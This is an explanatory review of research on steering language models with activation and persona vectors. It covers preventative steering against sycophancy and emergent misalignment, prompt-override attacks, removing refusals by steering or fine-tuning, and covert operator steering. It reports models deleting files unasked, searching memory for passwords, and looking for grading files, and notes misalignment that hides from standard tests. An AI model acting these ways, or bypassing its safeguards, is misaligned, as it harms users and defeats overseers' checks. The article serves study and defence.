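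Some of the flagged examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The second link makes sense in hindsight, because a model that answers a vague question has to guess what the user meant. But neither the team nor the language model that judged the data would necessarily have removed these examples. Flagging data this way is probably the study's most practical result for a hospital or law firm with a large archive of its own text, because it needs no change to how the model runs or trains. However, the model must write its own answer to every question in the archive.

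### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes a developer can't discard the data that gives a model an unwanted trait, because the data also contains what the model needs to learn. Anthropic compared two ways of training on such data without keeping the trait. The first, fine-tuning as usual and then subtracting the trait's persona vector whenever the model runs, reduced the trait but also made the model less capable in general. The second, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. It limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

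Adding a sycophancy vector during training can leave a model less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning would. Suppose a set of flattering training answers becomes probable only when the projection onto the sycophancy vector reaches 2, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces a projection of 2 by itself. In preventative steering, the developer supplies some or all of that projection by adding α times the unit vector to each activation throughout training. With α set to 2, the flattering answers are probable from the first step, so training should change the weights little in that direction. It can still change them in other directions to learn whatever else the data contains. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector and the projection falls back to 0.

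In this example, the coefficient α determines how much of the trait the finished model keeps. If α were 1, the weights would have to supply the other half, and the model would keep some of the trait. If α were 3, training would push the model's own projection down to −1, so it would end up flattering less than it did at the start. A real model has many layers and can fit its data in many ways, so its results never match this arithmetic exactly.

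Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested both methods on learning new facts, which any specialised model must do. Training a model on true facts that were missing from its earlier training data can also teach it to make up facts (hallucinate), because the new facts look much like invented ones. They wrote 1,000 facts from after December 2023, turned each into 20 short conversations and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on them. They then raised the steering coefficient until hallucination returned to its original level.

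| Qwen 2.5 7B | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered away from hallucination | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering the finished model removed more than half of what it had learned. Preventative steering reduced learning by 14 percentage points, a much smaller loss, but one that still matters for a specialist whose purpose is to know the new material. The model's MMLU score held steady, so it did not reveal this loss.

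Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering while training a model on accurate medical answers, which don't encourage any of the three traits. MMLU barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell below their starting levels, almost to zero, consistent with the example in which α is 3. So a developer who isn't sure whether a dataset is harmful might risk little by using the method, at least for traits that nobody wants.

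### Tests by other researchers

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering as a safeguard for companies that let customers fine-tune a model over the internet. These companies can't inspect every dataset closely, and they don't want a customer's dataset of bad legal advice to make a model generally malicious. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four harmful datasets, with and without an evil persona vector. They then asked the resulting models general questions to look for emergent misalignment, as well as questions in the field of the training data.

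| Training data | Misaligned on general questions: unsteered | With evil vector | Misaligned in the trained field: unsteered | With evil vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

On average the evil vector removed 96.6% of the misalignment on general questions, and computing it took less than an hour on one processor. On three of the four datasets it also stopped the model from fully learning the bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to teach a model something odd but fairly harmless. But it could help a hospital training a model on records that contain a few mistakes.

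Results were better on harmless tasks. With the vector added, the model learned arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped about as well as in ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 48.8% of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with 41.6% without the vector.

The method failed badly in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller Qwen model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at a coefficient of 1, the score stayed at 66%, and at 5 it dropped to 38%. This is probably because the vector changes the answers the model learns from. In ordinary fine-tuning those answers come from a fixed dataset, so steering can't change them. The experiment was small, but this is a serious limit for any developer who relies on reinforcement learning.

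Kaczér and colleagues instead recommended mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models gave especially low probability. When these made up 5% of the data, emergent misalignment fell by 94.3%, almost as much as with the vector. The model still learned its task in full, and in the maths experiment the harmless data didn't hinder reinforcement learning.

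Two related methods apply the same idea without adding a vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) puts the unwanted trait into the prompt, by instructing the model to misbehave during training and dropping the instruction afterwards. Anyone who can edit the training text can do this. It was weaker than the vector in the tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it only halved emergent misalignment from medical advice, but it didn't harm reinforcement learning. Casademunt and colleagues proposed the other method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It removes a concept from the activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds more of it. If the model can't use the sycophancy direction while it trains, strengthening that direction won't help it fit the data.

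Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for preventative steering in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They tested the two models from the original study and a larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning raised each trait to between 89% and 100% on the study's scoring system. The table gives the remaining levels at the highest steering coefficient they tried.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
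|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

This evidence suggests that preventative steering weakens a trait but doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain much of the difference in their results. The datasets also differed, and each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

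The more important finding is that steering with the hallucination vector sharply changed how often the models gave in to harmful requests. The usual measures did not reveal this side effect, since MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient rose and the answers stayed coherent. On HarmBench, a standard test, the share of successful attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, far more than hallucination itself fell. This change was welcome, but much of it may simply have undone harm from the fine-tuning data, which seems to have weakened the models' refusals considerably.

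The sycophancy vector had smaller and less predictable effects. On Llama, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the model did slightly better on a second safety test. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench result didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on the second test rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only one of these tests could easily have misjudged either model.

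Even good results on several tests might not show that preventative steering works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, can hide it, so that a model behaves well on standard questions but badly when a particular context triggers the misalignment. The study didn't test preventative steering, and Kaczér and colleagues measured general misalignment with only eight questions, each in three formats. A model could pass such a test and still misbehave in contexts the test doesn't cover.

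### What developers have documented

*Conditional misalignment* left out preventative steering because developers don't commonly use it when training models for release. The documented use of persona vectors is in auditing, where researchers examine a model's behaviour and try to explain it. In April 2026 Anthropic listed persona vectors, emotion vectors and steering among its methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published on the model's abilities and risks.

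One audit looked at destructive actions during coding, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers took records of real sessions at Anthropic, cut them off just before the destructive action and had an early version of the model continue them while being steered. Vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more often and take fewer destructive actions. Without steering, these vectors were less active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think. They were also more active in the trained model than in the version that had only learned to continue text, which suggests that training had made the model more careful. These results are close to what the persona-vector researchers had hoped for, and they come from a far more capable model than the ones those researchers started with.

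The audit also showed that weakening a "bad" feature isn't always the safest choice. When a model was searching a computer's memory for passwords it hadn't been given, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means without ever considering the risky option. In some other situations, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification suppressed it. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden act and the sense that it is wrong.

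During training, Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour and other concerns. It sampled records from reinforcement learning and flagged those in which a feature's activity was in roughly the top 1%. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched for files that might show how its task would be graded. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used the features' activity as a direct training signal. Rewarding a model for keeping a feature inactive could teach it to misbehave without activating the feature, which would make the monitor useless.

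Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, again includes steering among its tests. In one test, researchers weakened the model's awareness that its work would be graded and looked for changes in how it communicated. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the first version of the card also said Anthropic might use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the released Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. It now routes such requests to an older Claude model and notifies users of its apps when it does.

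## The case that prompts and fine-tuning do the job better

A developer who wants a cautious tax adviser can tell the model to be one. Sceptics therefore compare steering first with the simplest method that might get the same result, usually a few sentences in the system prompt, and then with fine-tuning. Much of the evidence for steering comes from comparing a steered model with the same model unsteered. This shows that steering has an effect, but a prompt might have had a larger one.

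Sceptics also doubt persona vectors because the usual method for making one starts with system prompts that bring out the trait, so the vector reproduces something a prompt had already achieved. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) explicitly trains steering methods to imitate successful prompts.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a large scale. It used versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and studied two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. For every concept, an OpenAI model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

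The models then had to carry out everyday instructions, chosen without regard to the concept, while working the concept in. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

s = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. An answer that discusses apple trees but ignores the question therefore gets 0.

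The researchers also tested how well each method detects a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
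| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and learns a small correction to the weights. LoReFT, which the study also counts as fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and learns an elaborate edit to the activations, so it is not clearly distinct from steering. ReFT-r1, the study's own steering method, learns a single direction per concept, trained jointly for detection and steering. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers steered with the feature whose published label matched the concept.

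At least three-quarters of the answers steered with difference in means scored 0, since the average was 0.239 and any answer that avoids a 0 scores at least 1 overall. The researchers had already chosen the best steering strength for each concept on a separate set of instructions.

The same method scored 74.4% on the 512-concept benchmark when researchers chose the tokens well. In that benchmark, a model that was supposed to be a number theorist answered questions about a number theorist's obsessions, whereas in AxBench the model has to bring up a concept where it doesn't belong. Methods in AxBench also steered only one layer at a time. Its concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge. A poor score on a concept such as "terms related to apple trees" is therefore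 only indirect evidence about how well steering works for a persona or a mood.

Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to nearly 1.1 on the larger one, while the score for difference in means hardly changed. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting.

Concept vectors did much better at detection than at steering. Difference in means ranked first, though not by a statistically significant margin, so the sceptics' case against steering doesn't apply to monitoring. The detection test was probably easy, however, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as difference in means but was nearly useless for steering.

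Steering strength can be varied continuously, and defenders of steering reply that prompting offers no equivalent. But the useful range may be narrow. In AxBench, increasing the strength always made the models worse at following instructions, whichever steering method the researchers used. In the earlier layers, too much strength eventually weakened the intended concept as well.

### Better vectors

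Several of the AxBench researchers then tried to improve steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argued that earlier methods had trained vectors with the wrong goal. Their method, called RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more probable than the ordinary one. It also trains for the reverse, by removing any positive projection along the vector:

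h′ = h − max(0, p)u

Here p is the projection of the activation h onto the unit vector u. Removing p from h should make the ordinary answer the more probable one. The same vector can then introduce a concept or suppress it.

| Model | Prompting | Vector trained with RePS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 |

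These scores use the AxBench scale, and those for Gemma 2 come from the layer where the vector worked better. On the 9B model, the vector scores nearly three times as high as difference in means at the same layer, and on the smallest model it beats prompting. From 9B upwards, it reaches 82% or 83% of the prompt's score. The larger models were tested on fewer concepts and with longer answers, so scores aren't comparable between rows, but the nearly constant ratio suggests that steering isn't closing the gap with prompting as models grow.

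The improvement also requires more computation. RePS has to backpropagate through the model to train each vector, as fine-tuning does, and the researchers ran 72 trial configurations for each method on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the larger models. Much of steering's appeal is that a vector can be extracted in under a minute, but the vectors that come closest to matching prompting's performance don't have that advantage.

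In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the features were better than their labels. They relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others gets the label "baseball". They filtered out rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then steered Gemma 2 9B with the best 50 matches.

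On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original result for sparse autoencoders. Poor labelling evidently caused many of the earlier failures. But LoRA had scored only about 0.6 on that model, and Jørgensen and Hansen took this figure from the original study without running LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting remained ahead and also scored higher with the new labels than it had before, so the new concepts may have been easier for every method.

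The scoring may sometimes be too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the label but received a 0 from the judging model, and in a small trial Danish students gave some answers higher marks than the judging model did. The trial showed no clear bias towards one method. Even so, they don't recommend steering for products, calling it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the steered model. They consider it useful for research, where it can confirm what a feature represents.

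### When users try to override the instructions

The best-supported reply to the sceptics is that a user can't tell a model to ignore a vector the developer adds to its activations, the way they can tell it to ignore its system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by using vectors and system prompts to keep certain content out of a model's answers. They first tried requests written to draw out that content, then attacks that told the model to ignore its system prompt.

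| Model | Request for the content: prompt | Request for the content: vector | Attack: prompt | Attack: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Prompting wins on every model when requests are written to draw out the content. The order reverses when users attack the prompt, and prompting does worse as the models get larger. The researchers think this happens because a model that follows instructions well also follows an instruction to disregard earlier ones. If that trend continues, system prompts will protect less and less against users who attack them directly.

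The two halves of the table come from different tests, since the attack tests used 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as whether to include a telephone number. The vector's score also depended on the layer, and at the other layer tested in the 9B model it scored 0.518 under attack, slightly below the prompt. An instruction to disregard the system prompt was designed to defeat prompts, and someone who knew about the vector might find a better way to counter it.

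In a second attack, on the 12B model, the user's message included many example exchanges that broke the rule. The vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt placed before the message and about as well as one placed after it, though a system prompt placed after the message tended to leak to the user.

A developer might get the same protection from fine-tuning, because a user can't delete a change to the weights either. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested only steering vectors against the attacks, so their results favour steering over prompting but not over fine-tuning.

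### Inputs that move the wrong way

For a product, the average effect of steering may matter less than its worst cases. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined these worst cases in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets tested a single behaviour, such as accepting correction or preferring immediate rewards. Each question had two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour.

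The team computed a vector for each set by difference in means and applied it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to these measurements against strength and called its slope steerability. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it pushes the model away from the behaviour.

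The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. On several sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Models were easier to steer towards answer A on some sets and B on others, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when extracting the vectors. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

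An invented example shows how an average can conceal this. Suppose a pharmacy steers its chatbot to be more cautious and rates its caution from 0 to 10 on 100 questions, with every answer starting at 4. Steering raises 80 answers to 6 and lowers 20 to 3, so the average rises to 5.4. If the pharmacy then doubles the steering coefficient and every effect doubles, the average rises to 6.8, but the 20 answers fall to 2. If those 20 answers concern doses for children, steering has made the chatbot more dangerous.

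Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. In some tests they extracted the vector under an ordinary prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In others they extracted it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user discouraged it, or the reverse. Behaviours that could be steered well when the prompt stayed the same could generally be steered well when it changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But the effects were weaker on average after the change, and vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want steering when the model wouldn't otherwise behave as they wish.

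The finding that steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs shouldn't be applied directly to current methods. Tan and colleagues added the vector at one layer and only at the last token, and their models had to choose between two options. Later researchers have steered many tokens and layers, judged free text, chosen more carefully which token to read, and trained the vectors. These changes have raised average scores a lot. But the main results of AxBench, RePS and the 512-concept benchmark are all averages, so they don't show how often a vector still backfires.

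### Where steering matches fine-tuning

Personality is where steering compares best with prompts and fine-tuning. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's procedure for persona vectors to extract vectors for both ends of the five traits that psychologists often use to describe people, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They then compared steering against prompts and fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B. The test, PersonalityBench, has about 90 questions per trait, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer showed the requested personality. The ratings for the two ends of a trait are added together, for a maximum of 10.

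| Method | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 9.61 | 0.49 |
| Persona vectors | 9.60 | 0.74 |
| Prompt with a detailed description of the trait | 9.43 | 0.83 |
| Prompt with a single adjective | 8.39 | 0.96 |
| An earlier steering method | 8.20 | 2.10 |

Vectors can therefore match fine-tuning at expressing a requested personality, without any training. Their lead over the detailed prompt is more modest. About 70% of it comes from openness and most of the rest from neuroticism, while scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion differ by at most 0.02. The lead also depended on Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the contrasting prompts used to derive the vectors. When a small Qwen model wrote them, the vectors scored 9.28, below the detailed prompt.

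Feng and colleagues say their method has lower variance than fine-tuning, but their own results show the opposite. A fine-tuned model was more consistent from answer to answer, and the pharmacy in the example would need that consistency.

PersonalityBench is also a narrower test than AxBench. Its judge rates only the trait, so an answer can score well without being useful, and most methods already score close to the maximum. This probably explains much of the difference between steering's poor results on AxBench and its near-perfect score on PersonalityBench.

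The same study shows most clearly how steering strength affects a model's traits. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B at four strengths and had another OpenAI model rate each trait from 0 to 100. In a separate check, ratings of this kind agreed closely with those of three human experts.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
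| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering can produce intermediate levels of a trait, but equal steps of the coefficient don't produce equal changes. The score for "careless" jumps by 81 points as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, while the score for "dependable" has no room to rise because the model was already dependable. A developer would have to measure how each trait responds to the coefficient before relying on it. The study didn't test whether a prompt asking for a "slightly" or "extremely" nervous answer would have given similar control.

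The last row also bears on the claim that steering can reach behaviour that prompts can't. A model trained to be considerate may ignore an instruction to be selfish, but here it largely resisted the vector too. On Llama 3 8B, the antagonism vector did succeed, scoring 4.75 out of 5, but a prompt got the same score, according to the study's appendix. Steering may still reach some behaviours that prompting can't, but these personality traits provide little evidence of it.

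Steering Qwen towards "inventive" and "nervous" together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as steering towards each alone. Feng and colleagues then had the model set its own steering coefficients before each reply in a conversation, so that a food-truck owner with a long queue would sound harassed. A judge preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. However, the model set those coefficients based on a prompt about the situation, and the study didn't compare steering with a prompt that simply told the model to sound harassed.

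The extra prompt also weakens the argument that steering takes up no context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A fixed vector does save the space a system prompt would occupy, which could matter for a long persona description. But choosing new coefficients for every reply adds another round of processing, and Bartoszcze and colleagues list longer computing times among the risks of such methods. Fine-tuning uses no context either, and a developer can merge a LoRA correction into the weights so that it adds no work when the model runs. Merging isn't practical for a company that serves thousands of personalities from one model, because switching between corrections takes time. Such a company might reasonably prefer vectors if it had checked each one on the questions its customers ask.

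## The case that easy steering is a hazard

A company that can switch a chatbot's personality by swapping vectors could also give it one that its customers wouldn't have chosen, perhaps without their noticing. Anyone else who can alter the model's activations could do the same. Steering also works in both directions, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) points out that the vectors that make a model refuse harmless requests can also make it comply with harmful ones.

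### What the *Science* study showed

The *Science* team demonstrated the danger themselves. When they weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine, according to UC San Diego. MIT News describes a similar experiment in which a model explained how to rob a bank. Strengthening other concepts produced political bias, the flat-Earth answer about the Blue Marble and a claim that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. In the 2025 version of the work, Beaglehole and colleagues also got a model to produce Social Security numbers, and verification services accepted ten in a row. UC San Diego says it's unclear whether the numbers were real.

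These examples show that steering can get past a model's safeguards, but not how often it succeeds or how useful the answers would be to a criminal. A model's plan for a bank robbery may be no more useful than one from a film. The speed of the method is more worrying. It extracts a concept in under a minute, and the team have made their code public. They warn about the risks, but see the method mainly as a way to find and reduce vulnerabilities.

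Removing refusals and slanting a persona tend to harm different people. Someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants the answers for themselves, and any victims are other people. A chatbot with a hidden political slant harms the people who use it, since they think they are talking to an ordinary assistant. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which presents another steering method, warns that such tools could amplify partisan bias, suppress dissent or manipulate framing.

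*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found steering powerful for regulating mood but unreliable for controlling facts or identity. That unreliability offers only some reassurance, because an attacker needs much less reliability than a developer does. A vector that backfires on a fifth of questions could make a medical chatbot unusable, but an attacker who wants one harmful answer can ask again.

### People who hold the weights

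Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can strengthen or weaken any concept they can find in it. The model runs on their own machine, so its developer receives no record of the conversations. Filters that block harmful answers don't help, since the user can switch them off. Partly for this reason, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves such filters out of the safeguards it treats as specific to open-weight models.

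If a hospital runs an open-weight model for its patients, an intruder with access to the model's activations could change the assistant's character without altering the weights. Checking that the weights file was intact wouldn't reveal the change.

The *Science* study could not test closed models, but they can probably be steered too, since Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview in its own audits. A closed model is protected from outsiders mostly because they can't access its activations.

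This protection is less useful if equally capable open models soon appear. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's general index of capability. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A particular dangerous skill might take more or less time to reach open models, but restricting access to a closed model seems to give months of protection rather than years.

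### How much risk steering adds

Researchers who publish work on steering refusals often reply that it gives attackers little they don't already have. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) argues that prompts alone can already defeat safeguards, whereas steering requires access to the weights. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which is an older and better-known method.

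The best evidence on this point comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, all with about 8 billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each tampered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker.

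Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. The various kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, and in a smaller trial, fine-tuning also worked on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights. One attack altered the model's internal representations while it ran, as steering does, and had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The comparison with steering is indirect because this attack differs from adding a concept vector, but it supports the view that a determined attacker with the weights has little need for steering.

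Steering could still matter to people who lack the patience to prepare a dataset and train a model. Radhakrishnan also told MIT News that his method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". If he is right, this presumably applies to harmful concepts too. It would then be less reassuring to argue that prompts already work.

### What defenders can do

Defenders can use the same vectors. Before releasing a model, a developer can weaken its refusal concept, see which harmful requests it then answers, and decide whether to release it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also suggests building monitors on concept vectors. These would help an honest operator, but someone who wanted the unsafe behaviour would remove them.

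Developers therefore want safeguards that survive tampering, and have tried to train them into the weights. Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B among their 21 models. One had gone through simulated removal of its refusals during training, which makes it especially relevant to steering. None of the five held up against every attack. A defence called TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Another, CRL, kept the model's accuracy and reduced the damage from well-meant fine-tuning, lowering the average harmfulness score from 0.35 to 0.26. It made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, but might still be worthwhile for a hospital that only wants to avoid weakening its own model's safeguards by accident.

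The researchers then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. On Qwen 3 8B, for example, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may stop a careless attacker, but developers' claims about them need outside testing. Hossain and colleagues cite the review of open problems, according to which papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while in other researchers' tests the best defences resisted only several hundred.

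All of these defences are meant to preserve refusals, so even a successful one might leave the model's persona unprotected. Someone could steer a model into believing in a NASA conspiracy while it went on refusing dangerous requests.

Another idea is to train a model to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, to do this. The best one detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. But detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. They became easier to steer on a test of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and their baseline compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 points on another test. The result may matter more for audits, since a developer who steers a model to test it can't assume that the model won't detect the steering.

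Some resistance to steering appears without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes, 2026) describes signs that Llama 3.3 70B can detect when steering has pushed it off topic and correct itself. The researchers steered the model towards body positions while it answered a maths question. They didn't test steering towards harmful content, or whether an attacker could evade the mechanism, so it's too early to count this as a defence.

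### Customers and users of closed models

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can't alter its activations directly, but can still change its character a great deal by choosing the training examples, as the experiments with bad car advice showed. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which carefully constructed datasets produced harmful behaviour without triggering the provider's checks on the data. They also found in their own tests that even harmless fine-tuning tends to make models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

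But here the provider has a good chance of noticing if the model's character has changed, because it holds the original model, the dataset and the finished model. It can measure all three with persona vectors and withhold the finished model if necessary. It can also apply defences during and after training, which nobody can impose on a person training an open-weight model at home. People who later use the customer's chatbot have none of this information, so they depend on the provider's checks.

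A user limited to a chat window can change only the text the model reads. That may still be enough to shift the model's persona, since Anthropic notes that models that are usually professional can adopt evil alter egos or amplify a user's delusions. But the shift normally affects only that user's conversation, and the provider can look for it in the transcript.

### Operators who steer in secret

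Operators, who control how a model runs and serve it to the public, are in the strongest position to misuse steering. Steering probably adds more risk here than it does for removing refusals, because it is hard to notice and easy to adjust. A steering vector adds no text to the conversation for users to extract, as they sometimes do with a system prompt. The operator could also apply it only to certain users or topics, or only in the week before an election, whereas a fine-tuned model has the same weights for everyone until the operator replaces it.

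*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) makes a similar argument about a related technique, in which the operator adjusts the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it picks one. This can change the text without leaving any instruction that an ordinary user could find. Altering the activations leaves no such instruction either, which helps an operator who wants to hide the change.

Such a change could be subtle. Beaglehole and colleagues had two steered models review "average" versions of 100 items, and the ratings followed the steering coefficient, with moderately positive and negative reviews as well as extreme ones. The reviews remained detailed and specific to the item. In one case a steered model praised a student's poor homework. A shop could use the same method to make its assistant slightly kinder about its own products. No single answer would look wrong, so a customer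 would have to compare many answers with the unsteered model's to notice.

The closest documented case is Anthropic's withdrawn plan to limit Fable 5's help with rival models. The plan became public because the system card described it. An operator who published nothing might have gone undetected.

Researchers have developed outside audits for a related kind of deception, in which a provider advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that customers can't see the weights or the machines, so they have to infer which model is running from its answers. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which facts they have learned. In an audit of 28 services that resell access to models, 7 gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer,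 so the practice seems common enough to worry about. The same questions might miss a steered model, however, because a steering vector for political bias could leave its answers about most obscure facts unchanged.

*API-TAIL* (2026) might miss steering for a different reason. It checks 200 answers for signs that a provider has substituted another model for the advertised one, and it has to avoid flagging providers who have only chosen different settings, such as another default system prompt. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model writes individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. A steering vector applied to every answer could also shift them all together, so the audit might classify it as a legitimate setting.

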